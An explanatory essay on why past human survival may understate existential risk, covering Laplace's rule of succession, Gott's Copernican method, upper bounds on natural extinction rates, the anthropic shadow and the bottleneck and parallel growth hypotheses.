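# Why people underestimate existential risk: the argument from past survival, and the bottleneck and parallel growth hypotheses

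## The argument from past survival and two pictures of the future

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Many people think this risk is small, often because humanity has never gone extinct. Humans have survived ice ages, plagues and two world wars, and prophets have repeatedly predicted the end of the world and been wrong. They conclude from this record that humanity will probably survive the next few centuries too. This inference is called the argument from past survival.

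Reasoning of this kind often works. If a village has stood beside a river for five hundred years without a flood, its inhabitants have good reason to expect no flood next year. But suppose that last spring someone built a dam upstream. The five hundred years without a flood now provide very little evidence about next year, because the village didn't face the threat of a dam in any of them. The villagers' forecast always depended on the river staying much as it was, though they had no reason to mention this until the river changed.

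The argument about humanity depends on the same kind of assumption. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years.
2. If extinction had been likely in a typical century, humans would almost certainly have died out by now. So it was unlikely.
3. Extinction will be about as likely in the coming centuries as it was in past ones.

Therefore humanity will probably survive the coming centuries.

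People who make the argument in conversation seldom state its premise that future danger resembles past danger. The conclusion does not follow without this premise, because the future could be dangerous despite a long safe past if something has changed.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a version of the argument that covers only natural dangers. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), Ord reasons that humans have lasted 2,000 centuries, so natural causes are very unlikely to wipe them out soon. He puts the chance of extinction or irrecoverable collapse from such causes at about one in 10,000 per century. The assumption that risk stays constant is fairly safe for natural causes, since human inventions do not make asteroids arrive more often, but it is much less safe for dangers that humans have only just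 created.

A critic can also challenge an earlier step in the argument, the inference from a long record of survival to a low past danger. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, does so in *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk* (2016). Torres suggests that there may be many dangers that human minds cannot conceive of, and then imagines the reply that such dangers must be highly improbable, because life on Earth has lasted some 3.5 billion years without succumbing to one. Torres calls this reply "deeply flawed" because observers could only find themselves on a world where no such catastrophe had happened, so they would see a clean record whether the danger was small or large. How much this objection weakens the argument is disputed, but unlike the worry about new technologies, it would apply even if nothing had changed since the Stone Age.

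### Existential risks and extinction paths

The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. An existential risk threatens all of humankind with death or irreversible damage. Bostrom excludes disasters that humanity could outlive, even ones as terrible as a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. "Global catastrophe" is a looser term. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some scholars apply it to a disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population.

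Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined. The argument from past survival hardly applies to those outcomes, since human survival does not show that our prospects are intact. The calculations below therefore cover only extinction.

Natural risks include asteroid and comet impacts, volcanic supereruptions, and diseases that evolve without human help. Anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, come from human action or technology. Some categories include both kinds of risk. Torres gives the example of pandemics, since a pathogen may come from an animal or a laboratory. Bostrom thinks rare impacts from space were probably the only significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century. He identifies the first human-made risk as the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite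 the atmosphere.

Physicists now know that the bomb could not have done that. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because decisions depend on the probability that people should assign given what they know at the time. Every probability of extinction discussed here is of this kind. Two people with different information can reasonably give different figures, and a figure can be reasonable even if the danger turns out never to have been real.

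An extinction path is a distinct way in which humanity could die out, such as an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic. The number of paths is different from the probability of extinction, though it is easier to work out and so tempting to use instead. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, which Torres wrote under the name Philippe Verdoux, Verdoux (2009) argues that more paths will usually mean more danger but don't have to. Humanity might be very unlikely to go down a new path, or the invention that opened it might also close an old one.

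The danger can also grow while the number of paths stays the same. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, explains this with the philosophical distinction between types (kinds of thing) and tokens (individual instances). If ten laboratories can build a lethal virus where only one could before, an engineered pandemic is still a single path, but it could now start in any of ten places.

### Observation selection effects

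An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only those who survived, or who exist at all, can collect it. The standard example is from wartime aviation. Suppose an air force maps the bullet holes in bombers that return from raids, and finds many on the wings and fuselage but few on the engines. It would be a mistake to put extra armour on the wings because they have more holes. Most bombers hit in the engine crashed, so their holes are missing from the map and the engines look safer than they are.

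Torres's objection compares humanity to a bomber that returned from its mission. Human history contains many disasters that killed part of the population and none that killed everyone, and it would look that way however common extinction-level disasters were. The risk is harder for humanity to estimate than for an air force, which knows how many aircraft it sent out and can count those that didn't return, because humans have no record of how many civilisations have arisen.

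### The hazard rate

Much of the disagreement about humanity's prospects is about how the hazard rate changes over time. The hazard rate is the probability of extinction in a given year or century, provided humanity has survived until then. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) uses the term slightly more broadly, for the risk of any existential catastrophe per period.

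Human mortality shows that a long record of survival does not imply a low risk of death. A ten-year-old in a rich country is very unlikely to die within the year. A ninety-year-old has survived far longer but is much more likely to die. Nobody expects the ninety-year-old to live another ninety years, because we know that the hazard rate rises with age. For humanity as a whole, we have no record of other cases that would show how the hazard rate changes over time.

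To find the chance of lasting several centuries, one takes the chance of surviving each of them and multiplies. If *r*₁ is the hazard rate in the first century, *r*₂ the rate in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ).

The rates and their causes may differ from century to century. Each rate is the total for its century across all paths to extinction.

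A much-quoted figure from the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, a report for the British government, shows how a small yearly risk accumulates. The Review assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. *Existential Risks Are More Likely to Kill You Than Terrorism* (Torres, 2016) points out that this number was a convenient assumption, not an estimate from evidence, but it works as an example. The chance of surviving one year is 0.999, so the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.905. That leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction within the century. Adding up the yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. At the same rate, the chance of extinction reaches 63% over a thousand years, and survival becomes less likely than not after about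 690 years.

At the Stern rate, the hazard in the tenth century from now, provided humanity has lasted until then, is still 9.5%. But the chance, as judged today, that extinction will happen in that century is only about 3.9%, because there is a 59% chance that it will already have happened. People who hear that the risk in some distant century is 9.5% can easily confuse these two probabilities.

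The same calculation can be applied to the past. Had the yearly hazard been 0.1% throughout the past 200,000 years, the chance of humans surviving to the present would have been about 1 in 10⁸⁷. At Ord's natural rate of one in 10,000 per century, it would have been about 82%. This contrast gives the argument from past survival its force. Someone who accepts anything like the Stern figure for today must believe that the danger rose sharply in recent times, that the record is a poor guide to past danger for the reason illustrated by the bombers, or both.

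### The bottleneck and parallel growth hypotheses

Suppose that the hazard rate has risen. What happens to it next?

Under the bottleneck hypothesis, the hazard rate is high for a limited period, then falls and stays low. Whoever survives that period will probably last a very long time.

Under the bottleneck hypothesis, existential risk per unit of time is low and nearly flat for most of human history. It then rises steeply, beginning in the twentieth century according to most writers, and after a peak or a plateau it falls and stays down. The hypothesis does not specify how high the peak is or whether the dangerous period lasts fifty years or a thousand. Most philosophers call this period the time of perils.

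According to the parallel growth hypothesis, dangers grow along with technological capability, so the technologies that protect humanity from old threats keep creating new ones. The hazard rate therefore does not fall to a low level and stay there, no matter how many crises humanity survives.

On the parallel growth hypothesis, the graph starts with the same flat line and climb but has no lasting descent. The hazard rate might keep rising, level off somewhere high, or drop for a while after each new defence and rise again with the next invention. The outcome depends on defences as well as dangers. In *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres concedes that protective technology might also grow exponentially, matching the growth of risks and preventing disaster. The hazard rate could then stay low while dangers multiplied, and the parallel growth hypothesis would be false, because it requires defences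 to fall short as dangers increase.

The difference between the two curves matters little at first but a great deal later. In an example with invented numbers, the hazard is 10% per century for three centuries on both hypotheses. It then drops to 0.01% per century on the bottleneck hypothesis and merely stays at 10% on the parallel growth hypothesis.

| Chance of surviving | Bottleneck | Parallel growth |
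|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 73% | 73% |
| 10 centuries | 73% | 35% |
| 100 centuries | 72% | 0.003% |

This is a mild form of parallel growth. If the rate started at 10% and rose by one percentage point every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 21%. The bottleneck column still includes some risk. Even at 0.01% per century, humanity would more likely than not be gone after about 700,000 years. Humanity would have a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard rate kept falling, fast enough for the rates of all future centuries to add up to a finite number.

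The two curves are the same up to the peak, so someone living before it cannot use the present level of danger to tell them apart. A person who thinks the current century is extremely dangerous could hold either view.

The names "bottleneck hypothesis" and "parallel growth hypothesis" are descriptive labels, and no known author introduced them as a pair. The ideas are older than the labels. In the 2016 essay on strategies, Torres writes of "the bottleneck of heightened hazards that defines the current century" and hopes that humanity might find help in getting through it. (Biologists use "bottleneck" for something else, a time when a population shrinks to very few members. Some scientists believe that this happened to humans after the Toba supereruption about 75,000 years ago, though VICE's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* describes the claim as controversial.)

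In the 2009 paper, Verdoux expresses the idea of parallel growth by describing the benefits and dangers of new technology as twins that grow up together. More recently, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats general intelligence as an evolutionary trait and argues that "every major capability it confers carries a corresponding existential risk". Some writers use both pictures. Torres calls the current century a bottleneck and, in the same essay, predicts that new technologies will keep adding ways for humanity to die out.

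## How a record of survival is turned into a forecast

Suppose natural causes had given humanity a 1% chance of extinction in every century of its existence. The chance of surviving 2,000 such centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 540 million. Either our ancestors were extremely lucky or the natural risk is well below 1% per century, and Ord told AlterNet that it must be the latter. This form of the argument from past survival is hard to fault, but a forecast needs a number, and the argument doesn't establish how far below 1% the risk is.

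### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get such a number from an unbroken run of successes. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) retells the problem. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and the first *n* draws are all white. How likely is the next ball to be black? For human survival, each draw is a century, a white ball means humanity survives it, and a black ball means extinction.

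Black balls make up 0 out of *n* draws so far, but it would be rash to conclude that the urn contains none. Laplace's solution has three steps:

1. Before the first draw, treat every possible fraction *p* of black balls, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Statisticians call a starting distribution of belief like this a prior, and this one is a uniform prior.
2. If the fraction is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* white balls in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weight each value of *p* by this chance, so that values which made the run unlikely lose credibility. After rescaling, so that the total probability is 1, the density is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.
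3. Average *p* over the new distribution. The integral of *p*(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1 comes to 1/(*n* + 2).

This result, the rule of succession, gives the chance that the next ball is black as 1/2 before any draws, 1/3 after one white ball and 1/12 after ten. After 2,000 centuries of survival, it gives the chance of extinction in the next century as 1/2,002, or about 0.05%.

The rule also gives longer forecasts. The chance of surviving the next century is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance of then surviving the following one is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, most terms cancel, and the chance of surviving *m* more centuries is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For ten more centuries that is 99.5%, and for another 2,000 it is almost exactly a half. A risk fixed at 0.05% per century would give only a 37% chance of surviving another 2,000. The rule gives a higher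 chance because each further century of survival would be new evidence that the risk is low.

The uniform prior is an odd starting point, because it implies that, before looking at any history, the risk of extinction is as likely as not to exceed 50% per century. With so long a record, this hardly matters. If we count 200,000 years instead of 2,000 centuries and start with a uniform prior over the yearly risk, the chance of extinction within the next hundred years is still 0.05%. Another common prior, which puts extra weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, halves the figure to 0.025%. A prior seriously distorts the forecast only if it rules out very low risks from the start. Ord shows that a lengthening record eventually stops being reassuring to anyone who is certain that the hazard rate exceeds some minimum.

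The rule has to assume that every century, past and future, is a draw from the same urn, which amounts to a constant hazard rate. The forecast still improves with time because continued survival is evidence that this rate is low. Ord gives the example of a radioactive particle whose half-life nobody knows. The longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, although it is physically no sturdier than before.

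One person's survival is much less informative than humanity's. Life tables record the deaths of millions of people, so we already have a good idea of the risk of death at every age, and one person surviving another year adds almost nothing. We have no such table for humanity, so its own survival is a large part of the evidence.

A rising hazard would weaken the forecast without necessarily invalidating it. Ord also considers cases in which the hazard grows as a power of time, with an unknown scale. If it grew in proportion to humanity's age, the chance of extinction in the next century would double to about 0.1%, and the chance of lasting another 200,000 years would fall from a half to a quarter. Long survival would still be a good sign, but this effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

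### Gott's method

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a very similar forecast without an urn. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of how the idea began. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

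Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). He takes the Copernican principle, the idea from astronomy that our position is probably not special, and applies it to time.

Scientists often prefer 95% confidence to 50%, and the derivation is the same. Call the past duration *t*ₚ and the future duration *t*f. There is a 95% chance that we are observing the thing in the middle 95% of its life, with at least one fortieth of it behind us and at least one fortieth still to come. If exactly one fortieth is over, thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If thirty-nine fortieths are over, the future is one thirty-ninth as long. Hence, with 95% confidence,

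*t*ₚ/39 < *t*f < 39 × *t*ₚ.

For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, compares this with a forecast from the fossil record. Mammal species last two million years on average. That figure alone would give a randomly chosen mammal species between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years, and Gott finds the similarity between the two ranges "sobering".

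More generally, Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + *Y*) that the future will last at least *Y* times as long as the past. The next century is 1/2,000 as long as humanity's past, so the rule gives a 1/2,001 chance of extinction during it, close to the 1/2,002 from Laplace's rule.

Gott has tested the rule on things that end sooner than species do. On the day the 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By the 2007 paper, 40 of them had closed, all within the predicted limits. Gott also followed the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on that day in 1993. Assuming none would stay in office past the age of 100, the rule had succeeded in 295 cases and failed in 17, with one undecided. Its success rate in the decided cases was 94.55%, very close to the 95% it predicts.

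Caves, a physicist, responds with cases where Gott's rule goes badly wrong. If you happen to meet a woman on her fiftieth birthday, the rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and wakes to see that it has run for 20. The rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten do.

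Gott accepts that the method has limits. A wedding guest can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come specifically to see the marriage begin. Statistics on similar cases, such as those for American presidents, may also give a narrower forecast. But nobody has statistics on the lifespans of other intelligent species, so Gott argues that the Copernican estimate may be the best available for humanity.

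*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) distinguishes two situations that Gott's argument conflates. If we know that something is in progress but not how old it is, we can be 95% confident that it is in the middle 95% of its life. Learning its age only rules out total lifespans shorter than that age. The rest of the forecast comes from our prior, which is what we already believed about how long such things last.

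This also greatly weakens Gott's tests as evidence. A mixed group of leaders, some newly elected and some decades into their rule, should give a success rate near 95%, because most of them will be somewhere in the middle of their time in office. But the rule may still fail for leaders who have served a particular length of time. Gott makes a similar point about dogs, saying that the method should work across a whole sample but not for the youngest alone. Humanity is a single case of known age, so the method's success with plays and presidents does little to support its forecast for humanity.

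Gott's formula holds for a known age under one kind of prior, in which the chance of lasting beyond a time *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. Ord shows that a constant but unknown hazard rate, with a uniform prior over its value, leads to the same curve in the long run. The near-identical forecasts from Laplace and Gott come from much the same assumption, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence.

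Caves would restrict Gott's rule to things with no identifiable time scale. Humanity arguably has one, since we know roughly how long mammal species last. An average lifespan of two million years corresponds to a natural extinction risk of about 0.005% per century, a tenth of what Gott's rule gives.

### An upper bound on the natural rate

We can use the record to estimate how high the risk could be without choosing a prior. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) does this for natural risk, including risk from undiscovered natural dangers.

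The data are four possible starting dates for humanity's record of survival. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, which the paper rounds to 200,000. A find from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, although its skull has some more primitive features. The other two dates are our ancestors' split from the Neanderthals, about 588,000 years ago, and the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago.

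If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). The paper calculates this chance for many rates and divides each result by the chance at a rate of one in 100 million per year, at which survival to the present would be almost certain. The result is the rate's relative likelihood. We can discard a rate if its relative likelihood is very low, because our survival would be so surprising at that rate.

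If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of humans surviving for 200,000 years would be e^(−200,000/14,000), or roughly one in 1.6 million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, it would be about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore regard a natural risk above 1 in 14,000 per year as almost impossible and one above 1 in 87,000 as unlikely. Over a century, the two bounds come to about 0.7% and 0.11%.

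Earlier starting dates give lower risk figures. In the table below, the middle column applies Laplace's rule to the dates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, and the last two columns give upper bounds on the yearly risk, calculated by their method.

| Start of the record | Laplace's rule, next century | Risk unlikely to exceed | Risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago | 0.05% | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
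| 315,000 years ago | 0.03% | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 588,000 years ago | 0.02% | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 million years ago | 0.005% | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bottom row treats the genus *Homo* as a single survivor, which leaves out the extinctions of *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals during those two million years. It is not obvious that we should leave them out. The top row avoids this problem, so it is the safest one to rely on.

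A relative likelihood of one in ten does not mean a 10% probability that the risk is so high, because the probability also depends on a prior. Suppose someone starts out 99% confident that the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000 and gives the remaining 1% to a negligible risk. After learning about the 200,000 years of survival, this person should still be about 91% confident in the higher figure. If they had started out 99% confident in a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 instead, the same evidence would reduce their confidence to less than 0.01%, so the bound of 1 in 14,000 is the more secure of the two.

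If the hazard varied instead of staying constant, the same calculation puts an upper limit on its average over the whole period. To make the forecast, we then need to assume only that today's natural hazard is no higher than that average.

### Could only old species ask the question?

A long record of survival would be weaker evidence of low risk if only species with long records could examine them. Perhaps language, writing and science take so long to develop that any species able to date its own fossils must be old, whatever dangers it faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this could distort their bound. They add a variable for when a species becomes able to study its own past, and recalculate the likelihoods using only histories in which this happens before extinction.

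In their simplest model, the moment is equally likely to arrive in any year. Even if the average wait is billions of years, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and that observers take a million years on average to appear. Nearly every species then dies out before producing observers. The few that do produce them must have done so unusually fast, typically within about 1,000 years, and their observers look back on a short history. Observers with a record of 200,000 years would be very rare in such a dangerous world, so our own record is still strong evidence that we don't live in one.

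The calculation changes if observers cannot appear early. In the most extreme model, becoming an observer takes a fixed period. If that period is 195,000 years, everyone who asks the question has survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years are evidence about the danger. Less rigid models can also produce a serious bias, but only with extreme settings. In one, observers emerge after 16 separate steps, and the chance of completing them within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

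Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence about timing unreasonable. They point to artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is decent evidence that culture doesn't develop on a fixed timetable. It is weaker evidence about science, which appeared only very recently. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord admits that some theories of observation selection, if true, would create difficulties for the argument. (The proposed anthropic shadow is a related worry, about how often we should expect to find particular catastrophes in our past.)

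Other species offer a check that largely avoids the problem, since the fate of an unrelated mammal millions of years ago has little to do with whether humans are here to study it. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect puts a typical mammal species' chance of extinction at about 1 in 560,000 per year. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives a nearly identical background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, far too long for a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000.

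The rates of known natural catastrophes are also consistent with an extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 per year. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives one per 30 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years by one estimate, which would far exceed the bound if each one caused human extinction. Evidently they don't, since archaeological evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after Toba, the largest eruption of the past two million years.

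### What the record establishes about natural risk

The evidence for a low natural risk does not depend on any one of these calculations. Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, put the total risk from all natural causes below 1% per century and probably below 0.1%. The *Summary of The Precipice*, an outline of Ord's 2020 book, gives a best guess of less than 0.05% per century and expresses extreme confidence that the risk is below 0.34%. A steady risk of 0.34% per century would have left humans about a one in 900 chance of surviving this long.

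Ord's own estimate for the next hundred years, one in 10,000, is lower still because it also draws on what scientists know about particular dangers. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he puts the risk at one in a million for asteroids and comets, one in a billion for exploding stars and one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, so nearly all of the total comes from supervolcanoes. Astronomers have helped lower the asteroid figure by finding what they believe are all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across and checking that none will hit us this century.

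The natural hazard may have fallen over time. For much of the past 200,000 years humans lived only in Africa, so a disaster there might have killed them all. They now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops. But some natural dangers may have become worse, which is why Ord excludes naturally evolved diseases from his total for natural risk. People are now more likely to set off an outbreak of such a disease and, because they travel so much, more likely to spread it.

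The record of survival is of some use even where conditions have changed. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, for this to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by more than 14 on their most cautious bound, or by more than 870 on their most optimistic one. Anyone who makes the claim needs to explain how that happened.

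The usable record is shorter for a collapse of civilisation, because civilisation has existed for only about 5% of the time that humans have. It is shorter still for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and Laplace's rule gives a much higher risk after about eighty years of survival than after 200,000.

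## Why survivors see a misleading record, and the dispute over how much it matters

Laplace's rule treats each century of human survival as a white ball drawn from an urn. But a black ball would mean extinction, which would leave no one to see it.

Some writers conclude that the record is no evidence about disasters that would kill everyone. Torres writes in the 2016 essay that past survival "provides no useful information about the probability of certain existential disasters". Torres mainly has in mind dangers that humans cannot conceive of, just as a dog in Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 could not have understood that an atomic bomb was about to kill it.

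Scientists can study the causes of asteroid impacts as well as their history. For a danger nobody can conceive of, humanity's long survival is the only possible evidence, so the objection matters most there. Torres infers that estimates of the risk of annihilation may be too low, "perhaps by a lot", but the objection alone doesn't establish this. If survival is no evidence either way, we should believe whatever we would have believed without it, which need not be that the risk is high.

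### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, try to measure the bias. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, in one stretch of the past. Let *P* be the probability that it happens, and *Q* the probability that it leaves no observers if it does. (The paper uses *Q* for the opposite, the chance of survival, so the formulas look slightly different there.)

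If there were 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would strike 100 of them (*P* = 0.1) and wipe out the observers on 90 of those (*Q* = 0.9). Observers would remain on 910 planets, and only 10 of these would have the catastrophe in their past. That is about 1.1% of the planets with surviving observers, although the catastrophe struck 10% of all planets.

The general formula comes from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The chance that a catastrophe happened and left observers is *P*(1 − *Q*). The chance that there are observers at all is (1 − *P*) + *P*(1 − *Q*), which simplifies to 1 − *PQ*. So the share of survivors with a catastrophe behind them is

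*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

Anyone who takes this share for the true probability underestimates *P* by a factor of

(1 − *PQ*) / (1 − *Q*).

In the example, the factor is 0.91/0.1, or 9.1. Ćirković and colleagues get a factor of 5.5 for an eruption on the scale of Toba, assuming it has an even chance of happening in a million years and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it.

The factor depends mainly on how deadly the catastrophe is. With *P* still at 0.1, a catastrophe that kills everyone one time in ten gives a factor of 1.1, and one that kills everyone 99 times in 100 gives about 90. As *Q* approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

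The name "anthropic shadow" comes from a diagram with time on one axis and severity on the other. Small disasters can appear at any date, but very severe ones can appear only far enough in the past for life to have recovered and observers to have evolved since. The region for recent and very severe disasters has to be empty, and this region is the shadow. For instance, we could not discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth within the last million years.

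Ćirković and colleagues also plot the sizes and ages of known impact craters and find few large, young ones. This is weak evidence of an anthropic shadow, because giant impacts are so rare that the recent past would probably contain none even if observers could survive them.

Evidence from beyond the Earth can reduce the bias. Astronomers can search for asteroids directly, and they can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have stopped anyone on Earth from evolving. The Moon's craters last much longer than Earth's, but they are less helpful because scientists cannot date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago. The bias is harder to reduce for supervolcanoes, since nearly all the evidence about them is on Earth.

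### Evidence that does not depend on our survival

The bias also matters in physics, because the Earth's survival has been used to argue that particle accelerators are safe. Some fear that a collision could trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. A collision might also create a small black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for some 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

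Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, look for evidence that avoids this objection. For black holes and strangelets, they look at other planets and stars. If natural collisions often destroyed planets, we would expect Mars or Neptune to have collapsed, but neither has. Many stars have also lasted more than ten billion years.

Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because a bubble moving at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as the sight of it. Here Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay strikes a region of space once every *τ* years on average, the chance that the region is still intact at time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at time *t* if vacuum decay never happened. The formation dates that observers find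 for their own planets then follow a curve proportional to

*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/*τ*).

More frequent decay shifts this curve further towards early planets, because few regions stay intact long enough to produce late ones. If *τ* were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If it were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years, which is a chance of at most about one in ten million per century.

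In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) identifies a gap in the first published version of their argument. He points out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If the danger starts when a planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence of safety. In the extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and apply the formation-date argument to vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there.

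Tegmark and Bostrom also put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, assuming that dangerous collisions are at least a thousand times as frequent in nature as in accelerators. They call this risk "reassuringly small". Kent disputes the assumption. He also disputes that such a risk is reassuring, since an accident would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

The bound covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet and are unrelated to human activity. It therefore excludes nuclear war, engineered diseases, and any eruption that killed every human but left other species alive.

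### The firing squad

Philosophers use a standard thought experiment to test the claim that survivors can learn nothing from surviving. A prisoner stands before a firing squad, all the marksmen fire, and the prisoner is unharmed. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but it would still be odd to learn nothing from surviving, because survival is much more likely if the guns were loaded with blanks.

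Suppose that before the shots, the prisoner put the chance that the guns held blanks at one in 1,000, and the chance that every marksman would miss with live ammunition at one in a million. After the prisoner survives, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of blanks. The prisoner's inability to observe their own death does not affect the calculation.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) uses a similar case to show what goes wrong when someone ignores the evidence from their own survival. In a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick a gun at random, pull the trigger and survive. For the second round, you may keep your gun or switch. If survival were uninformative, you should have no preference. But if you plan from the start to keep your gun, you have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared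 with about 0.1% if you plan to switch, because switching guarantees a turn with the dangerous gun.

The same point holds for a player who cares only about making accurate forecasts. Suppose a player flips a coin repeatedly and dies if it lands heads. The coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. Before each flip, the player states a probability of heads, and a charity receives more money the more accurate the forecast is, whether or not the player lives. A fair coin produces ten tails in a row in only one game out of 1,024, so almost everyone who gets that far has the two-tailed coin. After ten tails, the player should therefore plan to forecast about a 1 in 2,050 chance of heads, the same figure that ordinary statistics would give. If survival were no evidence, the best forecast would be 25%.

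The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind factors like 9.1, but argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that people misapply it. The formula starts from a known probability of catastrophe and gives the frequency that survivors will tend to find, whereas scientists start from a frequency and want the probability. To work that out, they also have to consider how likely survival was in the first place.

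An example with 100 periods of history shows the difference. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in each period is either 10% or 1%, and each catastrophe has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Humans have survived all 100 periods and find exactly one catastrophe in their past.

| | If the rate is 10% | If the rate is 1% | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 100 periods | 1 in 12,500 | 40% | 1%, by about 5,000 to 1 |
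| Chance that survivors find exactly one catastrophe | 37% | 9% | 10%, by about 4 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 1 in 34,000 | 3.7% | 1%, by about 1,250 to 1 |

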